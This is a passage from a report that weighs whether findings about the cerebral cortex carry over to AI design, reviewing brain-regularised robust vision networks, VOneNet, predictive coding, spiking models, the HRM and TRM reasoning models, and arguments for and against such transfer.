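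Next they trained a standard 18-layer image network on two tasks together. It had to sort small greyscale pictures into ten categories, and it had to treat two photographs as similar to the extent that the mouse cortex did. The quantity it minimised was:

L = L(classification) + α × [arctanh S(network) − arctanh S(mouse)]²

The second term applies to each pair of photographs. The number α sets the weight given to the mouse data, and the arctanh function stretches the scale near its ends. Engineers call an added term like this a regulariser. It steers the network towards some solutions over others, without directly helping with the main task.

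At the highest noise level, the network with the mouse data classified about 50% of pictures correctly, compared with about 20% for the same network without the data. Guessing would give 10%. The network with the mouse data did slightly worse on clean pictures.

The controls make this experiment more informative than most. One network had to match the mouse similarities after the researchers had shuffled them, so that they no longer belonged to the right photographs. Another had to match the similarities in VGG19, an ordinary artificial network. Both coped with noise better than the plain network, though less well than the one with the real mouse data. For adversarial attacks, Li and colleagues measured the median size of the smallest change that fooled each network, so a larger number is better:

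| Extra training | Largest change to any pixel | Overall size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Similarities from VGG19 | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Real mouse similarities | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The real data did best on both measures, but the shuffled data, which carry no information about how a mouse sees any particular photograph, account for about half of the improvement. The best defence at the time was adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network during training and teach it the right answers. A network trained that way withstood changes of 0.029 to any pixel, more than eight times the change withstood by the network trained with mouse data. Li and colleagues fairly point out that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and protects less well against kinds of attack not used in training. If this is the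 algorithm IARPA had in mind, it outperformed ordinary networks but not adversarial training.

### What the mouse contributed

Li and colleagues said they did not know which property of the mouse's responses had helped. Four years later, an overlapping team had a likely explanation. In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) report that the network had mostly learned to ignore fine detail. The team included Ankit Patel, the MICrONS participant who doubts that AI needs such experiments.

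Mice have blurry vision. In the experiment, a typical neuron in the mouse's primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes) would have responded most strongly to a pattern with about 2.7 light and dark cycles across the photograph, compared with about 16 for a monkey in a similar experiment. Random noise and adversarial changes mostly affect fine detail, so they disrupt a network less if it relies on coarse shapes.

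The researchers tested this with hybrid pictures that combined the coarse structure of one object with the fine detail of another. The mouse-trained network classified the hybrids as the coarse object more often than the plain network did. The researchers then added a fixed blur to the input of an ordinary network, without using any mouse data. The blurred network resisted noise and attacks about as well as several networks that engineers had made robust with more elaborate methods.

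Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, tested another way to do without mouse recordings. They kept the formula of Li and colleagues but calculated the similarity of two photographs from their pixels. These similarities correlated strongly with the mouse's, at 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Used directly, they protected the network against some attacks but not others. When the researchers rounded them, so that very similar pairs counted as 1 and most other pairs as 0, the network became about as robust as one trained on mouse recordings and failed against the same kind of attack.

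Attias and colleagues count this as a success for ideas from the brain, since they would not have tried the formula without the earlier work. That is reasonable, but it means the neuroscience served as loose inspiration, because once engineers understood what the recordings contributed, they could get the same benefit from the photographs alone.

Monkeys are a better test because their vision is much sharper. In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) trained a network to classify small photographs into 200 categories while also predicting the responses of 458 V1 neurons from two macaques. The network became more robust to 9 of 14 kinds of image corruption, such as noise and blur, but not to simulated weather. Training on shuffled recordings gave no benefit. In the 2023 analysis, this network had shifted only a little towards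 coarse detail, so that shift does not seem to explain the whole gain.

Results on plain accuracy are less encouraging. Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, matched a network to recordings from monkey V1 more flexibly than earlier attempts had, and improved accuracy more. But shuffled recordings raised accuracy about as much as real ones, which had an advantage only against adversarial attacks.

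The strongest evidence for transfer now comes from human brain scans. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied networks that had learned to match scans of people looking at photographs, with one network for each of seven areas along the route that visual signals take through the cortex. Networks matched to later areas were harder to fool than networks matched to V1, to random noise, or to scans paired with the wrong photographs. That pattern is hard to explain as a side effect of adding any extra task.

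Shao and colleagues tested the blur explanation directly by training other networks to rely on coarse detail. These networks became only modestly more robust, even though their shift towards coarse detail was much larger than the one the brain scans had caused. The researchers also tested a second explanation. People recognise objects mainly from a narrow band of medium detail, and across the networks, reliance on this band correlated with robustness at 0.98. But training networks to rely on the band made them less robust. So the later visual areas seem to supply something useful that nobody has yet identified. The researchers suspect it lies in how the cortex groups images of the same object together and keeps different objects apart.

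By the report's test this is a direct transfer, with specific data and a sensible control, but it is narrow. The benefit is resistance to doctored images, measured against a network with no other defence. The method also transfers what a brain has learned rather than how it learns. Matching a network to the cortex is much like training one network to imitate another, which engineers do routinely. Until someone works out why the matching helps, engineers will need new brain scans for each new kind of data. *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control* (2026) extends the approach from vision to the control of movement.

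### Copying parts of the brain

Other engineers have copied a component of the cortex instead of using recordings from it. In 2020 Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues introduced VOneNet, which places a simulated V1 in front of an ordinary image network. The simulated V1 has filters that imitate the simple and complex cells Hubel and Wiesel described, with sizes and angles drawn from measurements in monkeys. It also adds random variation like that of real neurons. Training changes only the network behind the simulated V1.

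*Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) tested the idea with a serious control by comparing two simulated V1s. The first had filter properties spread evenly over the possible range, and the second had them in the proportions that biologists measured in monkeys. The second was about 9% more robust to corrupted images. This comes very close to meeting the standard for direct transfer, because a different finding about the cortex would have led to a different and apparently worse design.

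Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues suggest that VOneNet's filters may work largely as another kind of blur, and that its random variation may make it look safer against attacks than it is. Attackers usually find a harmful change by following the gradient, the direction in which the network's error grows fastest. Randomness hides this direction without removing the weakness, and an attacker can often recover the direction by averaging over many runs. The doubt about attacks does not affect the comparison of the two simulated V1s, which used corrupted images instead.

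The other components come from more distant sources, and engineers have tried only one of them at close to the scale of a large language model.

| Component | Task | Baseline | Result | Largest scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated V1 (VOneNet, 2020) | Classify attacked and corrupted photographs | Same networks without it | 18% better on a combined score, 3% better than the best other defences | Tens of millions of parameters |
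| Dendrite-like branches (2025) | Classify small images | Fully connected networks | Equal or better accuracy with far fewer parameters | Small networks |
| Predictive coding (2024–25) | Classify small images | Backpropagation | Equal in shallow networks, usually worse in deep ones | 128 layers, on simple tasks |
| Monty (2025) | Identify 77 household objects and their orientation | Vision transformers | Quicker learning, less forgetting, less computation | One object at a time |
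| Spiking language model (2025) | Language benchmarks | Open transformers of similar size | Comparable scores, with most units silent at any moment | 76 billion parameters |

**Dendrites** are the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. A standard artificial neuron adds all its inputs in one sum. In a real cortical neuron, each branch can combine its own inputs before the cell body combines the branches. Spyridon Chavlis and Panayiota Poirazi built networks on this plan, in which each branch receives only a small part of the image. For an image of 784 pixels, a standard unit connected to every pixel needs 784 weights. A unit with eight branches that each receive 16 pixels needs 136 weights, 128 for the pixels and 8 for the branches. However, fully connected networks are a weak baseline for images. Convolution already cuts the number of weights by much more, and engineers have other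 ways to remove connections that contribute little.

**Predictive coding** is a theory of what the cortex does and also a possible learning rule. It holds that each level of the cortex predicts the activity of the level next to it and passes on only the error. In the version that researchers use to train networks, the error at layer l is:

εₗ = xₗ − Wₗ f(xₗ₋₁)

Here xₗ is the layer's activity and Wₗ its weights. The researchers fix the input and the correct answer at the two ends of the network and let the activity in between settle until the sum of the squared errors stops falling. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error on one side of it and the activity on the other. Unlike backpropagation, this update needs no information from distant layers, so a synapse could plausibly perform it.

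In a large set of benchmarks that Luca Pinchetti and colleagues published in 2024, predictive coding matched backpropagation on convolutional networks of about five to seven layers but fell behind as the networks got deeper. Francesco Innocenti and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could train predictive coding networks of more than 100 layers on simple tasks by rescaling them, a technique that came from the mathematics of deep learning, not from the brain. Researchers in this field mostly aim to equal backpropagation. Even if they succeed, engineers using ordinary chips would have little reason to switch, because the settling phase takes extra computation at every step. A chip on which each connection learned locally might change that.

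**Monty** is the first system from the Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta. Hawkins thinks that the cortex consists of many copies of one small unit, the cortical column, and that each column learns complete models of objects by tracking where its sensor is on them. Like these columns, each of Monty's modules moves a small sensor over an object, stores what it senses at each location, and later compares new sensations with its stored models. Several modules can vote to reach an answer sooner. Monty learns new objects without overwriting its models of old ones, which is hard to do with ordinary networks.

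Monty is the most thorough attempt to build AI from a theory of the cortex, which makes the result hard to interpret. Neuroscientists still dispute whether the cortex repeats one circuit, let alone whether each copy stores models of objects. Monty could also work well even if Hawkins is wrong about the brain, since storing features at locations in space is a sensible way to recognise solid objects. The result covers only 77 household objects, and nobody knows yet whether the design would extend to language or abstract reasoning, as Hawkins expects.

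**Spiking networks** replace the continuous numbers that pass between artificial units with brief pulses, so on a suitable chip, a unit uses almost no energy when it isn't sending a pulse. A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain in 2025, in versions with 7 and 76 billion parameters. It is by far the largest test of a brain-derived component listed here. The researchers converted existing transformer models and trained them further on about 150 billion word fragments, far less text than a new model would need. Most of what the system learned therefore came from the original models' ordinary training.

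The main gain was in speed, with the 7-billion-parameter model starting to answer an input of four million word fragments more than 100 times sooner than a standard transformer. This speedup came from a form of attention that needs less computation, which engineers also use in models without spikes. The spikes left about 69% of the signals at zero, which should save energy on special hardware. But nearly all nervous systems use spikes, so even a large energy saving would not be evidence about the cortex in particular.

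### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (June 2025), Wang, Li and colleagues at a small company in Singapore presented HRM, a network whose design they based on the cortex. With only 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, it beat some much larger language models on a reasoning benchmark. This seemed to be the result that supporters of transfer had been hoping for.

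The benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, consists of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a grid before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3%, against 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7. Wang and colleagues also reported almost perfect scores on very hard Sudoku puzzles and on finding the best path through large mazes, where language models that reason in words had scored zero.

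Wang and colleagues cite three features of the brain. Cortical areas form a hierarchy, higher areas work more slowly than lower ones, and feedback connections let the brain refine an answer repeatedly. HRM accordingly has two modules:

z(low) ← f(z(low), z(high), x), at every step

z(high) ← g(z(high), z(low)), once every T steps

Here x is the puzzle and each z is a module's current state. The fast, low-level module works on details while the slow, high-level state stays fixed. After T steps, the high-level module updates using the result, which gives the low-level module a new starting point. Both modules run inside an outer loop, where the network produces a complete answer, decides whether to stop, and if not, continues from where it left off.

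ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, then analyzed HRM's components in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025). Konstantin Schürholt and colleagues first ran HRM on hidden puzzles. It scored 32%, which they considered impressive for such a small model. It scored 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

An ablation then suggested that the hierarchy, the most distinctively cortical part of HRM's design, contributed little. It replaced the two brain-inspired modules with a plain transformer of the same size and left everything else unchanged. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, and it matched HRM when the outer loop ran only once. HRM also used more computation than the transformer, which may account for some of the remaining gap.

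Most of the performance came from elsewhere:

- **The outer loop.** Allowing one round of refinement added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. The loop mattered most in training. A network trained with many rounds did over 15 points better even when it had only one pass at test time.
- **Training on the test puzzles' own examples.** HRM trains on the worked examples of the puzzles it will later face, though never on the answers. When the researchers removed all the other puzzles from its training, it still reached 31%, compared with 41% in the full setup.
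- **Extra copies of each puzzle.** The system trains on rotated, flipped and recoloured versions. Thirty versions of each puzzle came within 4 points of the full 1,000.

HRM also depends on a label that identifies each puzzle, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose label it has not met in training.

The outer loop is arguably brain-like too. Wang and colleagues cite the brain's feedback connections, and *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) likewise attributes HRM's gains mainly to recurrence rather than hierarchy. This qualifies the earlier observation that AI advanced by giving up recurrence. But the general idea of going over an answer again doesn't depend on any measurement of the cortex. As ARC Prize points out, the Universal Transformer, which engineers published in 2018, already had a refinement loop around a transformer and a learned rule for when to stop.

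The learning rule also has problems. HRM sends the error back through only the last step, which saves memory and, according to Wang and colleagues, fits the way the cortex probably learns. The mathematics behind this shortcut assumes that the network settles into a fixed state. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) found that HRM often violates this assumption. It can fail a puzzle with only one empty cell because it does not reliably stay at the right answer after reaching it.

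In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal published the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which keeps HRM's loop. Jolicoeur-Martineau examined what each part of HRM did and removed the parts that did not help, including, early on, those modelled on the cortex. A single two-layer network with about 7 million parameters replaces HRM's two modules, and training sends the error back through a full round of refinement instead of only the last step. TRM scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40% and 5% for HRM on the same public puzzles. On the hardest Sudoku set it raised the score from 55% to 87%. The paper won first place in the ARC Prize 2025 paper awards. TRM still needs a label for each puzzle, and with a blank or wrong label it solves none.

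## Is there a reason in principle why cortical findings should or should not carry over?

The successor to the Hierarchical Reasoning Model was smaller and performed better because it left out the parts modelled on the cortex. We can't tell from a few results like this whether cortical findings tend not to carry over to AI or whether engineers have so far picked the wrong features. Sceptics give four reasons to expect failure, and Steven Byrnes gives one to expect success. All five would also apply to future discoveries.

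### Chips do not have the brain's problems

The argument from hardware goes like this:

1. The cortex has to compute with cells that send spikes, change each synapse using information available nearby, and keep its wires short enough to fit in a skull.
2. Many of its features exist to cope with those limits.
3. Computer chips have different limits.

Therefore many features of the cortex solve problems that engineers don't have.

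Adam Marblestone, who worked on DeepMind's neuroscience team and now runs Convergent Research, suspects that most of the machinery inside neurons carries out operations that are simple on a computer. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he gives the example of a learning method that needs to rescale all the connections onto one unit. On a computer this takes a line of code, but a neuron probably has to send a signal to its nucleus, which then has to send something back out to all the synapses. Even a career spent studying the molecules involved would teach an engineer only that neurons rescale their connections. Marblestone allows exceptions, such as cells in the cerebellum that seem to store a time delay in the cell body.

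Chips can also do things that neurons can't easily do. In The Transmitter, Buonomano mentions the gates in some recurrent networks, which multiply signals to control what the network remembers. In the discussion below *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes raises the possibility that the algorithms behind human intelligence may be poorly suited to spiking neurons and that evolution used spikes because no alternative was available, in which case an engineer who copied the spikes would be copying a workaround.

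One argument that cortical findings should carry over is that brains and machines share some limits, including energy. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) suggest judging which biological details matter by separating those that constrain which algorithms a brain can use from those that merely support whatever algorithm it has. In a computer, the size of the memory determines which programs can run, while the chemical treatment of the silicon is vital but doesn't. They think the brain's constraints include its energy budget and the fact that a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate.

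A small calculation shows how those two limits work together. Suppose two neurons carry two unrelated quantities that each vary evenly between −1 and 1. Each neuron needs a baseline firing rate high enough that its signal never pushes the rate below zero. If each neuron carries one quantity, a baseline of 1 is enough. If each carries an equal mixture of both, with the same overall variation, the baseline has to be √2, or about 1.41, because both quantities are sometimes at their extremes together. Giving each quantity its own neuron therefore reduces activity by about 29%. Whittington and Dorrell think this helps explain why many neurons each respond to one identifiable thing.

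Energy can also affect which algorithm a network learns. In another of their examples, a network has to tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and a third input also indicates the answer. When the third input is strong, the network relies on it and needs only two neurons. When it is weak, the network uses a separate neuron for each of the four combinations of the first two inputs. Whittington and Dorrell show that the energy use of the two solutions would produce this switch.

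So a shared limit can lead a brain and a machine to the same algorithm. But engineers already impose both limits. They often penalise large weights, which works like an energy budget, and many of their networks use units that can't go below zero. Whittington and Dorrell also expect spikes, dendrites, ion channels and glia to matter little to the algorithm in most cases. They think the layers and local circuits of the cortex affect how neurons carry out an algorithm, but not which algorithm it is. If they are right, much of what a map of the cortex records is of little use to an AGI engineer. They admit their thesis is far from proven, especially for vision, where nobody knows the algorithm.

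Gershman is sceptical about most transfer from neuroscience to AI, but he accepts that biology can point engineers towards energy efficiency. AGI may not need to be efficient, though. Byrnes estimates that a computer could use about 10,000 times as much power as a brain before its electricity cost as much as a worker on his local minimum wage. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so the computer could use 200 kilowatts, which would cost $16 an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A shortage of data, which brains and AI systems can both face, is a more serious limit because money can't always buy more examples.

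### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from the history of AI that researchers should stop building their ideas about how minds work into programs. Programs with a lot of human knowledge built in do well at first and then stop improving, while programs that search or learn can use as much computing power as they get, and computing power keeps getting cheaper.

The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, engineers abandoned hand-designed edge detectors once networks could learn their own.

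The lesson seems to count against cortical findings too. A filter copied from V1 is built-in knowledge, and a large enough network with enough data will probably learn a filter that suits its task better. The plain network that developed like-to-like connections on its own fits this pattern.

But Sutton objects to building in the contents of minds, such as ideas about space, objects or symmetry. He wants researchers to build in "only the meta-methods" that can discover such things, and a learning rule taken from the cortex would be one. His examples are also about researchers who built in how they believed they thought, not measurements of how synapses change. He even accepts convolution, which draws more on research into the cortex than any other major technique in AI.

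This reply to Sutton's argument works for discoveries about how the cortex learns, but mostly not for discoveries about what a particular cortex has learned. The human cortex also has over a hundred trillion synapses, which is some evidence that a learning rule found there would scale.

A general learning rule can still be poorly suited to chips. Predictive coding, for example, is as general as backpropagation but takes more computation. The cortex's rule could also be inefficient on chips if much of it exists to help slow, noisy cells learn from local information.

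Marblestone disagrees with the emphasis on simple, general methods for another reason. He suspects that evolution built a lot of detailed knowledge into the brain's goals and rewards, which guide what the learning parts learn and when. This knowledge would help even at a very large scale. But much of it would lie below the cortex, so it would do little to support the case that cortical findings carry over.

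### Which details matter?

Gershman's main theoretical argument is about how to choose:

1. Nobody can copy every detail of the brain into a machine, and trying to do so would probably be a mistake.
2. An engineer therefore has to decide which details to copy.
3. Measurements alone don't show which details matter to the computation. For that, the engineer needs a theory of what the brain is computing.

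So an engineer needs a computational theory before they can choose well, and Gershman's history shows that such theories have mostly come from outside neuroscience.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much measurements can explain without a theory. They applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had already photographed the nearly identical 6507, traced its wiring and written a simulator accurate enough to run video games. The simulator let Jonas and Kording record all 3,510 of the chip's transistors, and they treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its "behaviours".

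Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the circuit that carries it out. To add two numbers, for example, it takes them from small stores called registers, passes them through an adder and saves the result. Then it fetches the next instruction. A successful method would have revealed at least part of this cycle.

| Method | Result on the chip | What engineers know |
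|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several apparent "cell types" | There is only one physical type of transistor |
| Remove one transistor at a time | Some are essential to only one game | They belong to general circuits, such as adders |
| Compare activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors are strongly "tuned" to brightness | None of the five examples directly controls it |
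| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that look like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products |
| Test which regions' activity predicts activity elsewhere | Some real influences | The method missed others |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns match the clock and the read–write signal | These signals are real but don't explain how the chip computes |

The removal experiment is the easiest to misread. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Removing any one of the remaining 385 affected only one or two of the games. A neuroscientist who found such cells in an animal might wrongly conclude that some were dedicated to a single behavior, the equivalent of a transistor dedicated to Donkey Kong.

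The chip should have been easier to understand than a cortex, because it has one kind of component, it does exactly the same thing every time, and the researchers could measure or remove anything. But the comparison has limits. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they used the methods naively, and they simulated the chip only as it started up each game, so their data missed much of what it can do. They also warn that brains differ greatly from processors and came about in a very different way.

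The wiring map allowed a perfect simulation of the chip because engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, but the same data did not explain how the chip works. Similarly, a cortical map could help emulation without giving AGI engineers a new design.

Engineers can also choose details by trial and error, though, so Gershman goes too far when he says that choosing them without a computational framework is impossible. For example, researchers needed no full theory of V1 to find that a simulated V1 works better with the mix of filters found in monkeys. But trial and error is difficult because the cortex has far more details than anyone can test, especially if some of them help only in combination.

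Findings can also help engineers choose between theories they already have. Jonas and Kording say that a good guess about a system's structure would be fairly easy to test. Gershman accepts a version of this, which he calls convergence. If engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence of it in the brain, this is a good clue that the engineers are on the right track. For example, neural activity is partly random, and engineers have several ideas about how randomness could be useful. It could help a system escape from a poor solution, explore new actions, or consider many explanations of what it sees. Evidence about which of these the cortex uses randomness for would help engineers decide which idea to pursue, but it wouldn't give them a new algorithm.

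The neuroscientist György Buzsáki rejects using ideas from AI and psychology to study the brain. As Marblestone describes his view, researchers should first find the brain's own basic operations and then invent words for them. If Buzsáki is right, the cortex may well contain principles that no engineer has thought of, but researchers will probably take a long time to recognise them.

### A map of what one brain has learned

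By Byrnes's argument, a complete map of the connections in an adult human's cortex would mostly record trained parameters, the result of decades of learning. An engineer who wants a system that can learn new tasks needs the learning rule instead.

The cortex's learning rule is probably much easier to understand than the representations it produces, as is the case in AI. Marblestone wants to know how the cortex learns, and doesn't mind if how it represents specific things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, remains unknown.

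Researchers have made real progress in understanding the insides of AI models, although Buonomano's point about ChatGPT suggests that even a perfect record of the weights explains little. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) describes units in vision models that respond to cats, and a pattern inside a language model that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic strengthened that pattern, and the model began to mention the bridge in answers about other topics.

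In some small networks, researchers have worked out the whole algorithm. Whittington and Dorrell mention networks that learned to do clock arithmetic, in which 10 + 5 makes 3 on a twelve-hour clock. It turned out that they treat each number as an angle and combine the angles with a rule from trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

Here A and B are the angles that represent the two numbers. A full turn of the circle brings the sum back to its starting point, as on a clock. Few people would have guessed this method, and the researchers found it by studying a trained network.

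Language models are much harder to understand. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, finds that explanations usually cover only a narrow set of abilities, prompts or neurons. So trained parameters can reveal how a network works, but slowly. A brain map is a worse starting point than a file of weights, because researchers can run an AI model on any input, change any weight and run it again, which nobody can do with a slice of dead tissue.

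The researchers in these studies didn't have to discover how the network learned, because engineers wrote the learning rule. Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, tested whether someone could infer the rule by observing a network. They ran 1,056 training experiments on artificial networks, each with one of four learning rules. Two were common forms of backpropagation, and two were more plausible for a brain. They then used another program to identify the rule from simple statistics of the weights and activity during training. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, but the best program rarely confused one rule with another. It did nearly as well on network designs that were new to it.

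Weights worked well for identifying a learning rule only when the researchers could measure them almost perfectly. Activity was more reliable when the measurements were noisy or covered only some of the units. Nayebi and colleagues suggest that recordings from several hundred neurons, repeated at wide intervals while an animal learns, might be enough to identify a learning rule.

This supports Byrnes's view of connectomes, since a map shows the connections at a single moment and usually gives only a rough idea of their strengths. It also suggests that other research on the cortex could supply what engineers need. But in these tests the right answer was always one of four known rules. If the cortex uses a rule that nobody has thought of, a program like this would pick the nearest wrong one, and researchers would again face Gershman's problem of needing the right theory first.

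A connectome also records more than trained parameters. In *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), Grace Lindsay discusses describing a network by its architecture, goal and learning algorithm, without listing what every unit computes. A map of the cortex would show a good deal of its architecture, including which areas connect and through which types of cell. Marblestone expects it to rule out many theories of how the cortex learns. Researchers don't yet know, for example, whether the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, connects to hearing areas in the same way as to visual areas. Byrnes agrees that a map would give indirect clues about learning, so he and Marblestone disagree mostly about how useful those clues would be.

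### The case for transfer

Byrnes's argument that cortical findings can carry over starts from what circuits are for:

1. A useful brain circuit helps the animal by exploiting some regularity in its surroundings.
2. The useful part of what the circuit does therefore has an understandable explanation, even if nobody can make sense of its mechanism.
3. If people can explain what a circuit does and why it helps, they can write ordinary code that does the same.

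Engineers could therefore copy what the cortex does without understanding its neurons.

Byrnes's main example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a circuit that controls the stomach movements of crabs and lobsters. Neuroscientists have long had a map of its connections. In a 1980 paper, Allen Selverston asked whether such circuits could be understood at all. Since then, researchers have found that the same neuron can behave very differently in two animals, and can change over time in one. Byrnes took these facts from Matthew Cobb's book *The Idea of the Brain* and says he didn't check them, but Eve Marder's laboratory has published strong evidence of the same kind. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder reported simulations of more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell circuit. Versions with very different cells and synapses produced almost the same rhythm.

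The rhythm itself is easy to write down:

output = sin(2π × t / T)

Here t is the time and T is the length of one cycle. The real circuit also works several muscles in a fixed order, and it keeps that order when warmer water speeds up the rhythm. A programmer can reproduce this with a few more lines that give each muscle its own starting point in the cycle and let T depend on temperature, so the example still seems sound.

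Byrnes gives a similar example from electronics. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design a circuit of 37 logic gates that could tell two tones apart. The task was simple, but the circuit relied on odd physical effects and behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (2026) applies a related idea to single cells. A simple description of a neuron's inputs and outputs can predict its behaviour well and still be compatible with very different computations inside the cell. An engineer may not care which of these computations the neuron actually performs.

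Byrnes thinks the cortex has a clearer job than the hypothalamus and brainstem. In his account, the cortex learns patterns, builds a predictive model, and uses the model to choose actions that bring rewards, so any useful feature of it should help with one of those tasks. He is much less confident that features of the hypothalamus and brainstem have such neat explanations, because an instinct could help an animal in 500 common situations and harm it in another 499. He expects the principles of human intelligence to be easier to work out than the full design of a microscopic worm's nervous system.

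The weakest step is the assumption that every useful function has an explanation people can understand. A patch of cortex that has learned French is useful, but a full account of what it does might be as long and messy as French. Marblestone cites an argument by Konrad Kording and Tim Lillicrap that a network trained to predict something very complicated may do computations that nobody can ever summarise. The assumption is much safer for the learning machinery. Byrnes seems to have this distinction in mind in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety series just finished*, where he compares understanding the brain well enough to build brain-like AGI with knowing how to train a convolutional network.

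The crustacean example can also be used against brain research, since programmers can write a sine function without studying a lobster. The easier a brain function is to explain and code, the more likely it is that engineers already have it. Byrnes says that the cortex uses some techniques that people already understand and some that they don't, and only the second group could teach engineers anything new. His argument gives a good reason to think that engineers could use those techniques once someone had explained them, but it does not show how many there are or whether engineers will find substitutes first.

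### How uniform is the cortex?

Byrnes is most confident about the cortex partly because he thinks it is fairly uniform. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in the 1970s that all cortical areas share a basic circuit. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts this idea with the view that the brain is a messy collection of mechanisms, each evolved for its own task. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes also uses uniformity as one of four lines of evidence that the cortex acquires its abilities almost entirely by learning.

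Some experiments support the idea. Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. Neurons in the auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, much as neurons in the primary visual cortex do, and the ferrets could use this area to see. In people who have been blind since early childhood, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and disrupting it with magnetic pulses makes them misread letters.

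But the areas also differ visibly under a microscope. In 1909, Korbinian Brodmann used such differences to divide the human cortex into more than forty areas. The fourth layer is thick in V1 and hard to find in the motor cortex. In monkeys and people, V1 also has far more neurons beneath each square millimetre of surface than most other areas.

A 2018 study by Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues at the Allen Institute found that two areas of mouse cortex, one for vision and one involved in planning movements, contain partly different types of cell. The researchers measured which genes were active in nearly 24,000 cells. Almost all the types of inhibitory neuron appeared in both areas, but most types of excitatory neuron, which carry nearly all the signals from one area to another, appeared in only one. The rewired ferrets' auditory cortex also never became a normal visual cortex. Its map of angles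 was less orderly, and the animals saw less sharply with it.

Cortical circuits therefore vary between areas, as even defenders of the single-circuit idea, such as Jeff Hawkins, accept. Byrnes's argument can still hold, because it requires only that the areas learn in the same way. Engineers routinely train networks of different shapes and sizes with the same learning rule, and thicker layers or different output cells in the cortex could be similar variations.

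The ferret results are consistent with this weaker claim but don't prove it. Pictures are full of edges, so two different learning rules could both produce cells that detect them. Nayebi and colleagues found that two of their rules led to similar accuracy on photographs, although the program could easily distinguish the rules by what happened during training. Neuroscientists have not yet settled which rule operates in even one area of the cortex. They could look for a shared rule by recording from two areas while an animal learns and checking whether the same rule explains the changes in both.

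## Which weaknesses of current AI could cortex research still help with?

If the cortex has a learning rule that engineers lack, current AI should be weak at whatever that rule does well. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador and colleagues name three weaknesses that they doubt larger models will fix: AI struggles with the physical world, learns in a way that leaves it brittle, and needs enormous amounts of data and energy. They propose principles from neuroscience to address each one, but most of these principles draw more on other parts of the nervous system than on the cortex.

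| Weakness | Proposed principle | Where it mainly comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Physical world | Design the body and its controller together | Limbs, skin, retina and spinal cord |
| Physical world | Predict the results of one's own actions | Retina and cortex |
| Brittle learning | Memory systems that learn at different speeds | Hippocampus and cortex |
| Brittle learning | Chemical signals that control when and how much to learn | Cell groups below the cortex |
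| Brittle learning | Layers of control, from fast reflexes to slow planning | Spinal cord, cerebellum and basal ganglia, with the cortex at the top |
| Brittle learning, inefficiency | Useful wiring before any experience | The genome |
| Inefficiency | Sparse signals, with memory and processing in one place | Neurons in general |

Discoveries about the cortex would therefore help mostly with prediction and with slow, lasting learning.

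### Robots and the physical world

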